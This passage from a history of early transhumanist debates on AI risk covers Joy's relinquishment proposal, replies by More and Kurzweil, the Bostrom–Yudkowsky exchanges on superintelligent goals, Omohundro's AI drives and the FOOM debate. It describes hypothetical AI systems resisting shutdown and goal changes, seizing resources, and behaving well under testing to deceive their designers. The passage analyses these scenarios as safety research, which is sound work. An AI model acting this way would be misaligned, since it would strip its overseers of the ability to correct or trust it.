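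The only option Joy saw left was "relinquishment", which means choosing not to develop a technology because it is too dangerous. He wanted people to give up some kinds of knowledge as well as some products. His best precedent was the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons. The United States had concluded that these weapons were hard to develop but easy for others to copy, so developing them would only create new threats to itself. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Verifying that the new technologies had been relinquished would require inspecting commercial laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale. Scientists would have to take something like a Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

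The precedent is weaker than Joy suggested. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, noted that the biological weapons treaty was being broken on a massive scale almost as soon as countries signed it. Those weapons also had no customers, whereas Joy was asking companies to give up products he expected to be enormously lucrative.

Joy's case against intelligent machines was less developed than his case against nanotechnology. Because he had spent his career struggling to make software reliable, he doubted that anyone could design a safe successor to humanity. He also borrowed Moravec's comparison of humans with the South American marsupials, most of which died out after better-adapted animals arrived from the north. But he treated robots mainly as another thing that could multiply out of control, and did not ask what goals a superintelligence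 would have or how its designers might choose them.

### More and Kurzweil reply

Max More answered in May with Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He called relinquishment unworkable because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical and military benefits. He added that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are far easier to detect than these technologies. If only responsible people stopped, others would be left with the most powerful tools. More therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster while also working on defences.

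More also called relinquishment unethical. He said that he too worried about human extinction, and saw it happening every day, one person at a time, through ageing and death, which he called "serial extinction". The phrase obscures a difference, because when people die one at a time, others survive them and new people are born. Evidence about the size of the danger could not settle More's deeper disagreement with Joy, because he wrote that he found "mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate" and that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved humanity's chances.

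More was angry that Joy had ignored the Extropians' twelve years of writing on these subjects. But More was careless too. He named Moravec instead of Searle as a participant in the conversation at the bar, and he complained that Joy never discussed Kurzweil's idea of merging with machines, which Joy did discuss and reject. More also sent the reply to the press. The release, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (More, 2000), which the Extropians read too, accused Joy of wanting people to "give up our future".

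More nevertheless conceded that nanotechnology and "runaway" AI were much greater dangers than genetic engineering. He wanted more thought about how to limit an independent superintelligence, and said that transhumanists had already discussed the danger of an "unfriendly" one. Yet he thought AI seemed to recede with every step towards it, and the main protection he proposed was still to merge with it, the sooner the better.

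Kurzweil had less to dispute, since he had given Joy the book that frightened him. In *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) said he shared Joy's concerns and often defended him against people who thought the dangers impossible. But he objected to the breadth of Joy's proposal. He argued that nanotechnology was the result of thousands of projects, each making something smaller, so there was no single programme to cancel, and that a broad ban would drive the work underground and leave terrorists with the expertise. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as the Foresight rule against replicators that can survive in the wild, together with regulation, surveillance and defensive technology.

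Kurzweil's test case was the computer virus. Experts had feared that viruses would ruin computer networks, but defences had kept the damage to much less than a tenth of one percent of the networks' benefits. He granted that viruses don't usually kill anyone, and argued that people would respond more intensely to a replicator that did. But programmers improved their defences by studying viruses that had already got through, whereas defenders against something that could destroy the biosphere in days would have to succeed the first time.

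Other critics doubted that anyone could make the judgement Joy wanted. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, asked whether cars had been good or bad for society on balance. If people could not answer that after a century of driving, he argued, they could hardly decide in advance which inventions to give up. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* filed his article under "relinquishment-regarded-as-harmful". Dertouzos was right about most inventions, but it takes far less foresight to see that people should not build a machine that consumes the biosphere.

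The Foresight group treated Joy as a colleague. They invited him to a session on the guidelines in May 2000, where he suggested that developers should have to carry insurance. They published the first public version of the guidelines on 14 June.

### The Proactionary Principle and the end of grey goo

Joy gained some allies outside computing. The environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama supported a moratorium, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004). By then the Extropians were more worried about the "precautionary principle", which in its strong forms requires developers to prove that a technology is safe. In February 2004 the Extropy Institute held an online summit to answer a report by the American president's bioethics council, and More turned the discussion into an alternative to the principle.

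In *The Proactionary Principle*, More put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology. He said that anyone weighing a restriction should also count what people would lose by it, such as the lives that a delayed medicine would have saved. He gave known threats priority over hypothetical ones, immediate threats over distant ones, more certain threats over less certain ones, and irreversible effects over temporary ones.

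These rules work well for pesticides and food additives, the sort of thing More had in mind, but are much less useful for superintelligence. In 2004 the danger from superintelligence was hypothetical, distant and uncertain, which would have put it near the bottom of the list, while its irreversibility would have moved it towards the top. More did not explain how to settle such a conflict. His advice to learn by acting also had the same weakness as his older case for free experiment, since it works only if somebody survives the mistakes. In version 1.2, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), he moved a little towards his critics. The opening of the first version had listed duties that apply when somebody proposes a restriction, and the new opening added responsibilities for people who develop and deploy technologies.

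At the same summit, Kurzweil (2004), in *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, called the contest between attack and defence "quite clearly a race". He wrote that "police" nanobots, or "blue goo", would fight grey goo. But unlike most people who worried about nanotechnology, he considered unfriendly AI "the most daunting challenge of all", because he saw intelligence as the most powerful force in the universe, and he offered no similar defence against it.

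Drexler, who had first warned of grey goo, meanwhile came to see it as less of a concern. Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004) announced a paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix arguing that nanotechnology does not need free-living replicators. The paper argued that specialised machines fixed in place, like the robots in a car factory, could make the same products more simply. Jacobstein later said that a machine taken out of such a factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. Drexler called grey goo "an obsolete distraction" in Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, though he still worried that people would use nanotechnology to build powerful weapons that do not replicate.

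### Changing the order of inventions

Nick Bostrom suggested a policy between Joy's and More's. He agreed with More that nobody could fully enforce a ban on a profitable technology, and with Joy that a single breach might be fatal. But he thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. In the 2002 paper, he called his policy "differential technological development", which meant slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, this means developing vaccines and sensors quickly while delaying new weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, it means having defences in place before many countries can attack.

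Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, compares the idea to the work of the Mohists, philosophers in ancient China who taught besieged cities to defend themselves, hoping to make aggressive war impractical. Unlike Joy's proposal, the approach can do some good without universal agreement, because delaying a weapon by a few months may give someone time to finish the defence. But it requires people to know which technologies are protective. A nanotechnological shield might need much the same machines as an attack, and mistaking one for the other would bring the danger sooner.

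In a ranking he offered as a basis for discussion, Bostrom placed a badly programmed superintelligence fourth among possible causes of sudden extinction, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. Yet he also thought superintelligence was worth having early, because it could help people build defences against nanotechnology more quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky had also wanted AI to come before nanotechnology, for similar reasons, though he was beginning to have doubts about how safe AI would be.

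The argument about nanotechnology made extinction a respectable subject among transhumanists and, for a while, gave some of them another reason to hurry AI. They had discussed extinction before Joy brought the subject to a large public. The Monterey workshop took place a year before his essay, and the Transhumanist Declaration, the founding statement of the World Transhumanist Association, mentioned extinction in 1998. Sandberg, Bostrom and More helped to draft it. They wrote that it would be tragic if fear and needless prohibitions kept people from the benefits of technology, and also tragic if a disaster or war involving advanced technology destroyed intelligent life. They preferred embracing new technology to banning it.

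In 2009 the association, by then called Humanity+, adopted a new version that gave risk much more space. It warned that people could lose most or all of what they value, and it called for heavy funding to reduce existential risks. It also replaced the general preference for embracing technology over banning it with a reminder that not all change is progress. Neither version singled out AI as a danger, and both included artificial minds among the beings whose well-being transhumanists should promote.

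## Which arguments made superintelligence look dangerous?

The case against superintelligence is largely about whether a very intelligent machine would have good aims, and what it would do if it did not. This differs from the danger of grey goo, which would destroy the biosphere without having any aims. Members of the Extropians list argued about the aims of superintelligent machines between December 1998 and March 1999, and some of the best-known papers of the next ten years develop points already made there.

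### Would a superintelligence be good?

Eliezer Yudkowsky was nineteen and wanted a Singularity as soon as possible. He distrusted human desires because he saw them as leftovers from hunter-gatherer life that served evolutionary ends. But he thought goals, like beliefs, could be correct or mistaken. Yudkowsky (1998) wrote on 2 December that choosing the wrong goal "is like having a hallucination". If so, a mind that understands the world far better than people do should also choose better goals, so people could build it and leave the moral questions to it.

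When Hal Finney asked whether an objective morality exists, Yudkowsky replied that the only honest answer was "I don't know". He argued, in something like a wager, that a superintelligence will find and follow the right answers if there are any, and that if there are none, his own goals, including the Singularity, are as good as anyone's.

Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, replied on 4 December that people already know some moral truths, such as that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. He argued that if it also matters that people now alive survive, then it matters when and how the Singularity happens. He felt pretty sure that it would be right to postpone it by a year if that would dramatically improve everyone's chances.

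Yudkowsky answered that if human survival was the moral thing, superintelligences would see that too. If morality did not bind them, "we have a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out except by trying. He asked whether Bostrom meant they should push harder, given that 150,000 people die every day. This argument from daily deaths, which Munafo wrote up much later, was therefore in use on the list by 1998. Yudkowsky's own reason for hurrying was that the longer the Singularity took, the more likely humanity was to wipe itself out first.

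Bostrom then objected that a very intelligent being might recognise what is good and still have no motivation to do it, since some very intelligent humans are also very wicked. He concluded that designers should give such a being strong moral drives and make it value human survival highly. On 6 December Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer".

His reasons have held up better than his conclusion. He argued that any values people wrote down would contain mistakes, and that a superintelligence would follow those mistakes to outcomes nobody had foreseen. For example, a rigid definition of "human" might keep people alive forever while forbidding them to upload their minds or even relieve their boredom. He estimated a 1% chance that such constraints would lead to paradise where the alternative was extermination. He also thought it would be immoral to ensure that the machines were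 kind to humans, because that would replace the right answer with a human guess.

When Yudkowsky asked, "What if we get it wrong?", Bostrom (1998) replied, "Then possibly we're fucked," though he thought the risk slim. He suggested that designers could add safeguards, such as a clause allowing humans to overrule the machine's other laws by democratic decision. Yudkowsky had compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop, and Bostrom proposed getting into the driver's seat early, while the truck was still slow.

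Bostrom and Yudkowsky each had one of the two worries that made up the later case for caution. Bostrom saw that intelligence would not supply good goals, but he expected careful people to supply them. Yudkowsky saw that people would probably specify the goals badly, but he hoped that intelligence would correct them. Someone who accepted both worries had no obvious reason to expect a good outcome.

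### Can a machine reason its way to better goals?

The argument resumed in February 1999 with Billy Brown, another list member. He pointed out that a machine given the rule that harming humans is wrong might extend it to all living things and blow up McDonald's to save the cows, but that it would later notice flaws in its values and improve them. Bostrom asked, "Improve according to what standard?" Anyone who changes a value for a reason is relying on some deeper value. The deepest values can change, as people's sometimes do at puberty, but Bostrom thought this hardly ever happens through deliberate choice.

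Yudkowsky disagreed. He wrote that people switch fundamental values whenever they change religion, and that his own had gone from "eat and sleep and survive" to "serve humanity", then to "bring about a Singularity", and now to "do what is right". Bostrom thought "do what is right" was nearly empty, because it sounded like a goal of doing whatever is best to do.

Bostrom made his own view precise by describing an imaginary robot, RatioBot, that exists on a computer screen. One part of it is a long list of possible states of its world, each with a number for how good that state is. The other part simulates every sequence of ten moves, looks up the results in the list, and picks the sequence that leads to the highest number. A cleverer RatioBot could plan further ahead and set itself subgoals, but no improvement in its planning would change the list.

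Yudkowsky objected that human minds do not work that way. He argued that a person's purpose rests on a justification, and that the person may abandon the purpose if the justification turns out to be false. He expected the same of AIs, and thought any goals people programmed into them would be wrong and would eventually be replaced. Bostrom replied "I don't understand that sentence" when Yudkowsky asked whether he considered his own fundamental values true.

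Bostrom's RatioBot example treated intelligence and goals as separate. He later called this idea the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he replaced the park benches of his 1998 example with paperclips. He wrote that a superintelligence might have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and would turn first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. He thought it might equally have the goal of serving humanity and no desire to rebel.

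The same paper explains why the goal would last. An agent judges every option, including rewriting itself, by its current goals. If its top goal is X, it will not change itself to pursue Y when that would lead to less X. Bostrom presented this as good news, since a friendly machine would stay friendly, but a machine with a mistaken goal would keep it for the same reason. He limited the argument to machines with a clearly identified top goal, and admitted that humans may not have one.

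Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible. It is a reason not to rely on intelligence to prevent a paperclip maximiser, though it gives no reason to think anyone will build one.

Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes, may still expect intelligent minds to converge on the truth. Their argument requires that moral facts exist, that a superintelligence would discover them, and that discovering them would move it to act. Bostrom could grant the first two premises. He wrote in 2003 that a superintelligence would answer moral questions more accurately than humans, insofar as those questions have correct answers. The dispute is about the third premise, because RatioBot could learn every moral truth and use that knowledge only to predict what humans will do.

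A realist can reply that nothing as simple as RatioBot could understand ethics, and that a mind capable of it would have goals that respond to reasons, as people's goals partly do. A toy example cannot refute that. But the reply is reassuring only if it holds for the first powerful machine people build, and even then it might not save them. In December 1998 Yudkowsky accepted, in a message that Paul Hughes quoted, that extermination "may be the ethically correct thing to do". By the end of 2004, he was calling his earlier belief in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences a mistake, although in 1999 he had put the odds at even.

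### Why opposite goals can lead to the same first step

The last round of the exchange began with Yudkowsky's claim that humanity's treatment by superintelligences was "a fifty-fifty coinflip". He still thought it offered ten times the hope of all the other happy outcomes combined. Brown found this too gloomy. He had heard many frightening stories about the Singularity, but none came close to making sense to him. He argued that if self-improvement was easy, a machine would soon go beyond nanotechnology to something more exotic and would not care about its supply of atoms. If it was hard, many minds would improve together and none would dominate. Either way, he wanted to go faster because people were dying in the meantime.

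Bostrom argued that if a superintelligent machine would benefit even slightly from using our atoms, it could kill everyone unless people had made sure it was ethical.

Brown answered that such a machine might think 10¹² times faster than a human. At that speed a day would feel like almost three billion years, so the machine would not wait while its tools rearranged the Earth, and would probably leave for somewhere like the surface of a neutron star. This argument assumes that the machine dislikes waiting and that it cannot both leave and send a slower copy to use the Earth.

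Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, worked out the general argument behind Bostrom's question. He posted *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) online and presented it in March 2008 at the first AGI conference, in Memphis, where he said the argument applied to every system discussed there. His example, in the transcript published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. If somebody switches it off, it wins no more games, so plans that prevent a shutdown score higher than plans that allow one. Better algorithms would help it win more of its future games, so it has a reason to rewrite itself. A careless rewrite might alter its goal, so it also has a reason to study its own design and protect the goal from change. Extra computers and money would also help it win. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro added that the robot would resist anyone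 who tried to make it value checkers as well, and might rob banks to pay for chess tutors.

The robot needs neither fear of death nor greed to behave this way. Omohundro called the tendencies "drives" and said that they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom later gave the name "instrumental convergence" to the broader claim that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, such as resources and self-preservation. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term familiar.

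To see how this fits with orthogonality, suppose that one machine's goal is to have as many paperclips in the world as possible and another's is to have as few as possible. Both have the same model of the world and predict the same results from each plan.

| Plan | Paperclips that result | Rank for the maker | Rank for the destroyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seize the steelworks, then make clips | 1,000,000 | 1 | 5 |
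| Make clips with the tools at hand | 2,000 | 2 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 3 | 3 |
| Melt clips with the tools at hand | 500 | 4 | 2 |
| Seize the steelworks, then melt clips | 0 | 5 | 1 |

The two machines rank every result differently except that of doing nothing, which both rank third. More facts about paperclips would not remove this difference, because both machines already work from the same facts. Yet the best plan for each begins with seizing the steelworks. Each also has a reason to stop its owners from switching it off, since being switched off would leave it with its third-best result. The table leaves out the people who own the steelworks because neither machine gives them any weight.

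There are exceptions. A third machine, whose goal was to keep the number of clips at 1,000, would do nothing if nobody else was likely to change that number. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions another, the goal of using as few resources as possible. Omohundro also described cases in which a machine would change its own goals. In one, which he credited to Carl Shulman, the machine adds a goal of taking revenge and tells its enemies about it so that they will leave it alone.

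A more basic objection is that programs need not plan over the whole world. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of moves its designers told it to search. More computing power would make it better at chess but would never lead it to consider whether it might be unplugged. This is true of chess programs, but Omohundro had tried to cover every design. He used a theorem from economics that an agent can be exploited unless it acts as if it maximises expected utility (the value of each outcome weighted by its probability). Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste money travelling from one to the next. But a program can be consistent about chess positions and have no preferences about anything else. The drives apply to machines that choose actions in the physical world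 by predicting their consequences, which many of the AGI researchers in Memphis hoped to build.

Omohundro thought there was still hope. He compared the chess robot to a human sociopath and noted that laws usually keep sociopaths from causing harm. He wanted designers to give machines cooperative goals and societies to reinforce those goals with similar laws. The laws would work only on machines too weak to defeat the people enforcing them, so safety depended more on the goals.

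### The dispute about smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had made a specific proposal for those goals in 2001. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire what the machines had learned into more intelligent ones as their basic values, rewarding them when people were happy and punishing them when people were not. Hibbard's model of intelligence was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever brings it more reward.

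In 2006 Yudkowsky, who by then had come to share Bostrom's worry, circulated a draft chapter that used the proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether such a machine would count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smiling human, and whether the galaxy would then be tiled with molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that this was contradictory, since it assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human one.

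Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued on SL4 that June, and Hibbard copied in three other lists. Yudkowsky granted that a superintelligence could easily tell smiling people from molecular smileys, but he asked whether it would put them in different categories. Nothing in a photograph marks it as a good example. If the training examples include smiling people, cats and boats, but no molecular smileys, then a rule that counts the smileys as smiles fits the examples as well as a rule that leaves them out. He returned to the point with a calculation in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side can take 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ forms, and every way of dividing those pictures into smiles and non-smiles is a different concept. The examples rule out many concepts but leave many more, and the machine's way of generalising determines which one it learns.

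He illustrated this with a story about the American army, which he said might or might not be true. Researchers trained a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks, and it correctly sorted photographs it had not seen before, but it did no better than chance in the army's own tests. The researchers' photographs of tanks all came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

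Hibbard replied that people routinely classify things by consensus, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to do the same "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans". He had also dropped hard-wiring in a 2004 paper and now wanted the machine to keep learning what humans and their emotions are. He complained, fairly, that Yudkowsky was still attacking the old version, but Yudkowsky addressed this only in a footnote.

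Hibbard was right that a superintelligence would know what people mean by a smile. But his answer assumes that the machine already has the goal of agreeing with people, and its designers have to instil that goal while it is still too weak to understand them well. The safeguard Bostrom proposed in February 1999, giving the machine a desire to interpret all its values as its creators intended, has the same difficulty.

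Yudkowsky also argued that the right concept of a smile would not be enough. A machine designed to produce smiles would seem to work while it was weak, because it could get them only by pleasing people, but a powerful one could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. A reader commented that such a machine might behave well in the early years mainly to deceive its programmers, since the few smiles it earned then would be trivial compared with the number it could produce later. If that is right, good behaviour under testing is weak evidence of good goals, and designers could not solve this problem by collecting more photographs.

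### Would one machine get far enough ahead?

All these arguments imply that a machine would have reasons to take what it needs. But a machine no stronger than those around it would usually do better by trading, so the danger depends a good deal on whether a single AI could quickly become more powerful than everyone else.

Billy Brown had set out conditions for that in January 1999. The first AI able to write software as well as a human would have to arrive before people had greatly enhanced their own intelligence, and after computers had become much faster than the brain, which Brown expected between 2010 and 2020. If programmers succeeded only after computers had become that fast, the first such AI would start with a large advantage in speed. Anders Sandberg, in a passage that Brown quoted in March, still expected rival groups to stay close behind one another.

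In 2008, Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they shared, about whether a single AI project could quickly outpace all the others. The subject got the nickname "FOOM", for the noise of a sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky pointed out that neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and he saw no reason to think that the brain's software is any closer to the best possible. He thought an AI that could rewrite itself would therefore have enormous room to improve and could use each improvement to find the next. Hanson expected AIs to develop inside a wider economy and to depend on thousands of innovations made elsewhere, so that no single project would leave the rest behind.

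In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson granted that the ability to redesign minds would be new. But he argued that dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over the past few million years, and overall growth had sped up greatly, suddenly and permanently only three times. One more factor was therefore unlikely to cause another such change. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that past eras of growth do not constrain what a new kind of mind can do. Extrapolation helps people correct a known bias, such as underestimating how long their projects will take, but that does not make it reliable in general. Three events are also very few to base a rule on. Still, Yudkowsky's prediction was more specific, and in 2008 he had no example of a machine that had improved itself in the way he described.

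Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson reported these figures in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, but thought people could probably learn little about him from the result, since contrarians usually win such debates.

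If Hanson is right, people would have time to notice and correct mistakes, and no single error in one machine's goals would decide the future. But a slow takeoff among many AIs has its own dangers. Bostrom had already worried in February 1999 that selection might favour AIs indifferent to human welfare, and he developed the idea in his 2002 paper on extinction. Even if no single machine seizes power, minds that spend part of their resources on things people value, such as play, may lose out to minds that spend everything on growth, until nothing of value is left.

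### What a second of delay costs

That paper also changed how people assessed potential harms. Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable. Genocide is terminal but local, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal, and would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom had presented an early version of the paper at a Foresight gathering in April 2001, and he thanked Bill Joy, among others, for discussing it with him.

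People can't learn to deal with existential disasters by surviving them, as they did with floods and epidemics. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of such a disaster below 25%. He proposed "Maxipok", a rule of thumb for maximising the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster.

Nick Bostrom's definition of existential disaster includes a permanent failure to reach a "posthuman" stage, so it is not an argument against technology. A civilisation that gave up advanced technology for good would count as such a disaster, even if everyone in it lived comfortably.

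In "Astronomical Waste", a paper published in the journal *Utilitas* in 2003, Bostrom started from a premise that every enthusiast for speed would have liked. Stars are burning, and nobody is using the energy. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to have about 10¹³ stars. Computers built around each one might perform 10⁴² operations a second, while a human brain needs about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore run

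10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

simulated human minds at once. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, which he put at about 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that a simulation would count as a person, he assumed 10 billion biological humans around each star. The loss is then still more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their first, second, third and fourth priority, even though the losses from delay seem to be an overwhelming argument for hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people can realistically cause will last decades at most. If the usable future is a billion years long, a delay of ten million years wastes 1% of it. Extinction wastes all of it, so lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth about as much as avoiding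 that delay. Bostrom estimated that a one-point reduction would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

The same percentage point was worth a delay of about a year on the older calculation, which counted only people already alive. The two figures rest on the same assumptions about AI and differ because the other also counts people who do not exist yet. Many philosophers reject doing so. They hold that a person who never comes into existence has lost nothing, so creating a happy person is not good in the way that saving one is.

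Bostrom took up this objection himself. A "person-affecting" view gives weight mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. On that view, extinction is still a catastrophe because it kills the living, but it has to be weighed against the deaths from old age that an earlier superintelligence might prevent. Speed matters even more if living people have some chance of enormously long lives. Bostrom had some sympathy for this reasoning. In March 1999 he told the list that, other things being equal, he would rather give a wonderful future to people who already existed than only to potential people, and he returned to the interests of existing people in 2026. His 2002 paper suggested that if a desirable future must include most people alive today, a smooth transition eighty years from then would itself count as an existential disaster.

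He defended the larger totals by arguing that many theories besides utilitarianism give a similar answer, provided they add up value across people and do not discount it heavily over time. Later writers mostly followed him. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that the phrase has come to mean the value lost by failing to expand into space, although the paper's title referred to the value lost through delay. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) restated the claim that, on many theories of value, even small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value.

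Despite these arguments, Bostrom did not yet want to slow AI down. *Ethical Issues*, from the same year as "Astronomical Waste", ends by recommending that superintelligence be developed "with great care, as soon as possible", still because it could protect people against nanotechnology. Suppose the danger from nanotechnology is 10%, the danger from superintelligence is 30%, and a good superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology. Building superintelligence first then carries a 30% risk, while building it second carries a 37% risk because people have to survive both dangers. But this calculation assumes that the extra years do nothing to make superintelligence safer. If they reduced its danger from 30% to 20%, the total risk of building it second would fall to 28%, making that the safer order.

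## How did Eliezer Yudkowsky move from speeding up AI to trying to stop it?

Nick Bostrom worried about superintelligence but remained enthusiastic about it, since he wanted it to be both early and safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected Bostrom's safeguards in 1998, so his views had to change more. He has documented his change of mind more fully than anyone else in this history. He had been posting his opinions since he was seventeen, and in the autumn of 2008 he reviewed them in a series of essays on *Overcoming Bias*, calling his younger selves "Eliezer1997", "Eliezer2001" and so on.

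In one of those essays, *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he warned readers about his memory. He could hardly bear to reread his old writing, people who were there had already corrected him once, and he was unsure what order things had happened in, "let alone what year". Surviving emails and web pages from the time are therefore a valuable check on his account.

Yudkowsky changed his mind twice, about twenty years apart. Between 2000 and 2002 he stopped believing that every superintelligence would be good and decided that he didn't yet know how to build a safe one, though he still meant to. In 2022 and 2023 he gave up hope that anyone would manage it in time and called for governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence.

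### "As fast as possible"

On 18 November 1996, Yudkowsky told the Extropians in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996) that he had published "Staring into the Singularity". He summed up its advice as an "Interim Meaning of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The announcement is firmer evidence of his views in 1996 than the essay, which he kept revising. A reader of the LessWrong post *timeline of major eliezer yudkowsky publications* could find no copy of the essay older than one he had updated in 2000.

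Two weeks later, he explained the reasoning behind "interim". People pursue most goals for the sake of other goals. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, wants the tissue to stop an itch, and dislikes the itch because evolution made it unpleasant, but evolution had no justification for doing so. Yudkowsky thought that a mind which questions all its goals would look for one that justifies itself. He called that goal the Meaning of Life and expected it to be the same for every mind. He couldn't find it himself, but much smarter minds, which he called "Powers", presumably could, so he thought the best thing he could do was help create them. They would then act on what they found, and so "the Powers will be ethical". He advised against giving them built-in laws, which might backfire. He added that if human lives turned out to have no objective meaning, he did not care, ethically speaking, whether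 the Powers ground people up for spare atoms.

Yudkowsky later traced this confidence to his childhood. He recalled that he had worked out his own ethics by thinking hard, and that nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma (a standard puzzle about cooperation) to a chimpanzee, so it seemed obvious to him that more intelligence would bring more morality. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008) he described reading Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out* at age nine. Pournelle was answering people who predicted famine and shortages, and Yudkowsky came to divide the world into the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards and the people who feared what they did not understand. Anyone who mentioned that technology has risks as well as benefits sounded to him like one of the fearful. He also recalled his father saying that the present system would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle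 industry. Yudkowsky made the same point in two documents dated 2000, which supports this memory.

### How a meaningless universe dropped out of the sum

By 1997, as he recalled in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky wanted an argument that nobody could escape. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning. If it has none, he reasoned, every outcome is worth zero. Then:

Building = *p* × (value of building if life has meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0

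Not building = *p* × (value of not building if life has meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0

The final terms are the same, so they can't affect which total is larger, however small *p* is. Yudkowsky concluded that people can act as if life has a meaning. Philosophers had failed to find that meaning in 2,500 years, so he thought the problem was probably too hard for humans and needed a superintelligence to solve it. He answered the objection that the superintelligence would exterminate humanity by arguing that either extermination was right, or nothing was right, in which case building the machine was not wrong.

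The algebra is correct, but the two cases don't cover every possibility. By "meaning", Yudkowsky meant a reason that would compel any mind whatever. There may be no such reason, and people may still care a great deal about what happens to them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that compelling reasons exist, and that building the machine is worth 10 if they do. His sum gives 5 for building and 0 for not building. Now suppose that in the other half of cases the machine finds no reason to spare anybody and uses their atoms, and that people count this as a loss of 100. The value of building falls to 5 − 50 = −45. (The numbers are invented, but any large enough loss has the same effect.)

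Yudkowsky later found the same flaw. He had assumed, without noticing, that what people mean by "right" is whatever would compel any mind. He also thought the argument had made him careless. Because it seemed to show that he could ignore the meaningless case, he saw no need to define "meaning" or "intelligence" precisely.

In *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS*, Yudkowsky (1998) gave a "moderate probability" to life being meaningless but didn't worry about it, because the possibility "cancels out". He thought it nearly certain that rational goals would displace arbitrary ones as a machine grew more intelligent. He listed the possibility that superintelligences would keep whatever arbitrary goals humans had programmed into them, but called it "totally improbable and incredibly dangerous" and said nobody should try it.

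### A new reason for the same plan

Yudkowsky recalls that his views began to shift in 1997 or 1998, during a debate about nanotechnology. Other enthusiasts were saying that defence would be easy and imagining walls of diamond. He replied that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, and that people could not even secure computer networks, where they control every one and zero. By the end of the debate, he had noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life was at stake. He decided that he must have been too attached to the benefits of nanotechnology to think about extinction. He still wanted humanity to develop AI at full speed, "but now, with a different reason": AI had to come before nanotechnology.

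Late in 1998, Yudkowsky told Billy Brown that he was in a hurry "primarily to beat the nanotechnologists". He expected grey goo within a few years if nuclear war did not come first. He refused to try to slow nanotechnology down because he thought that would only put it in the hands of Saddam Hussein instead of Zyvex, an American company. He asked whether Brown really trusted humans more than AIs, and said that he himself might trust two other people and himself, but "I'd trust an AI over any of us".

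Brown had never found grey goo plausible. He argued that even a fairly specialised assembler would have more parts than a space shuttle, so progress would come in small steps and no group would get far ahead. He trusted no single being with unlimited power, and preferred a Singularity brought about by many nearly equal individuals who could restrain one another. This is a good answer even if AIs are usually more trustworthy than humans, because a community has some chance of correcting one bad member, while nobody could correct an all-powerful machine.

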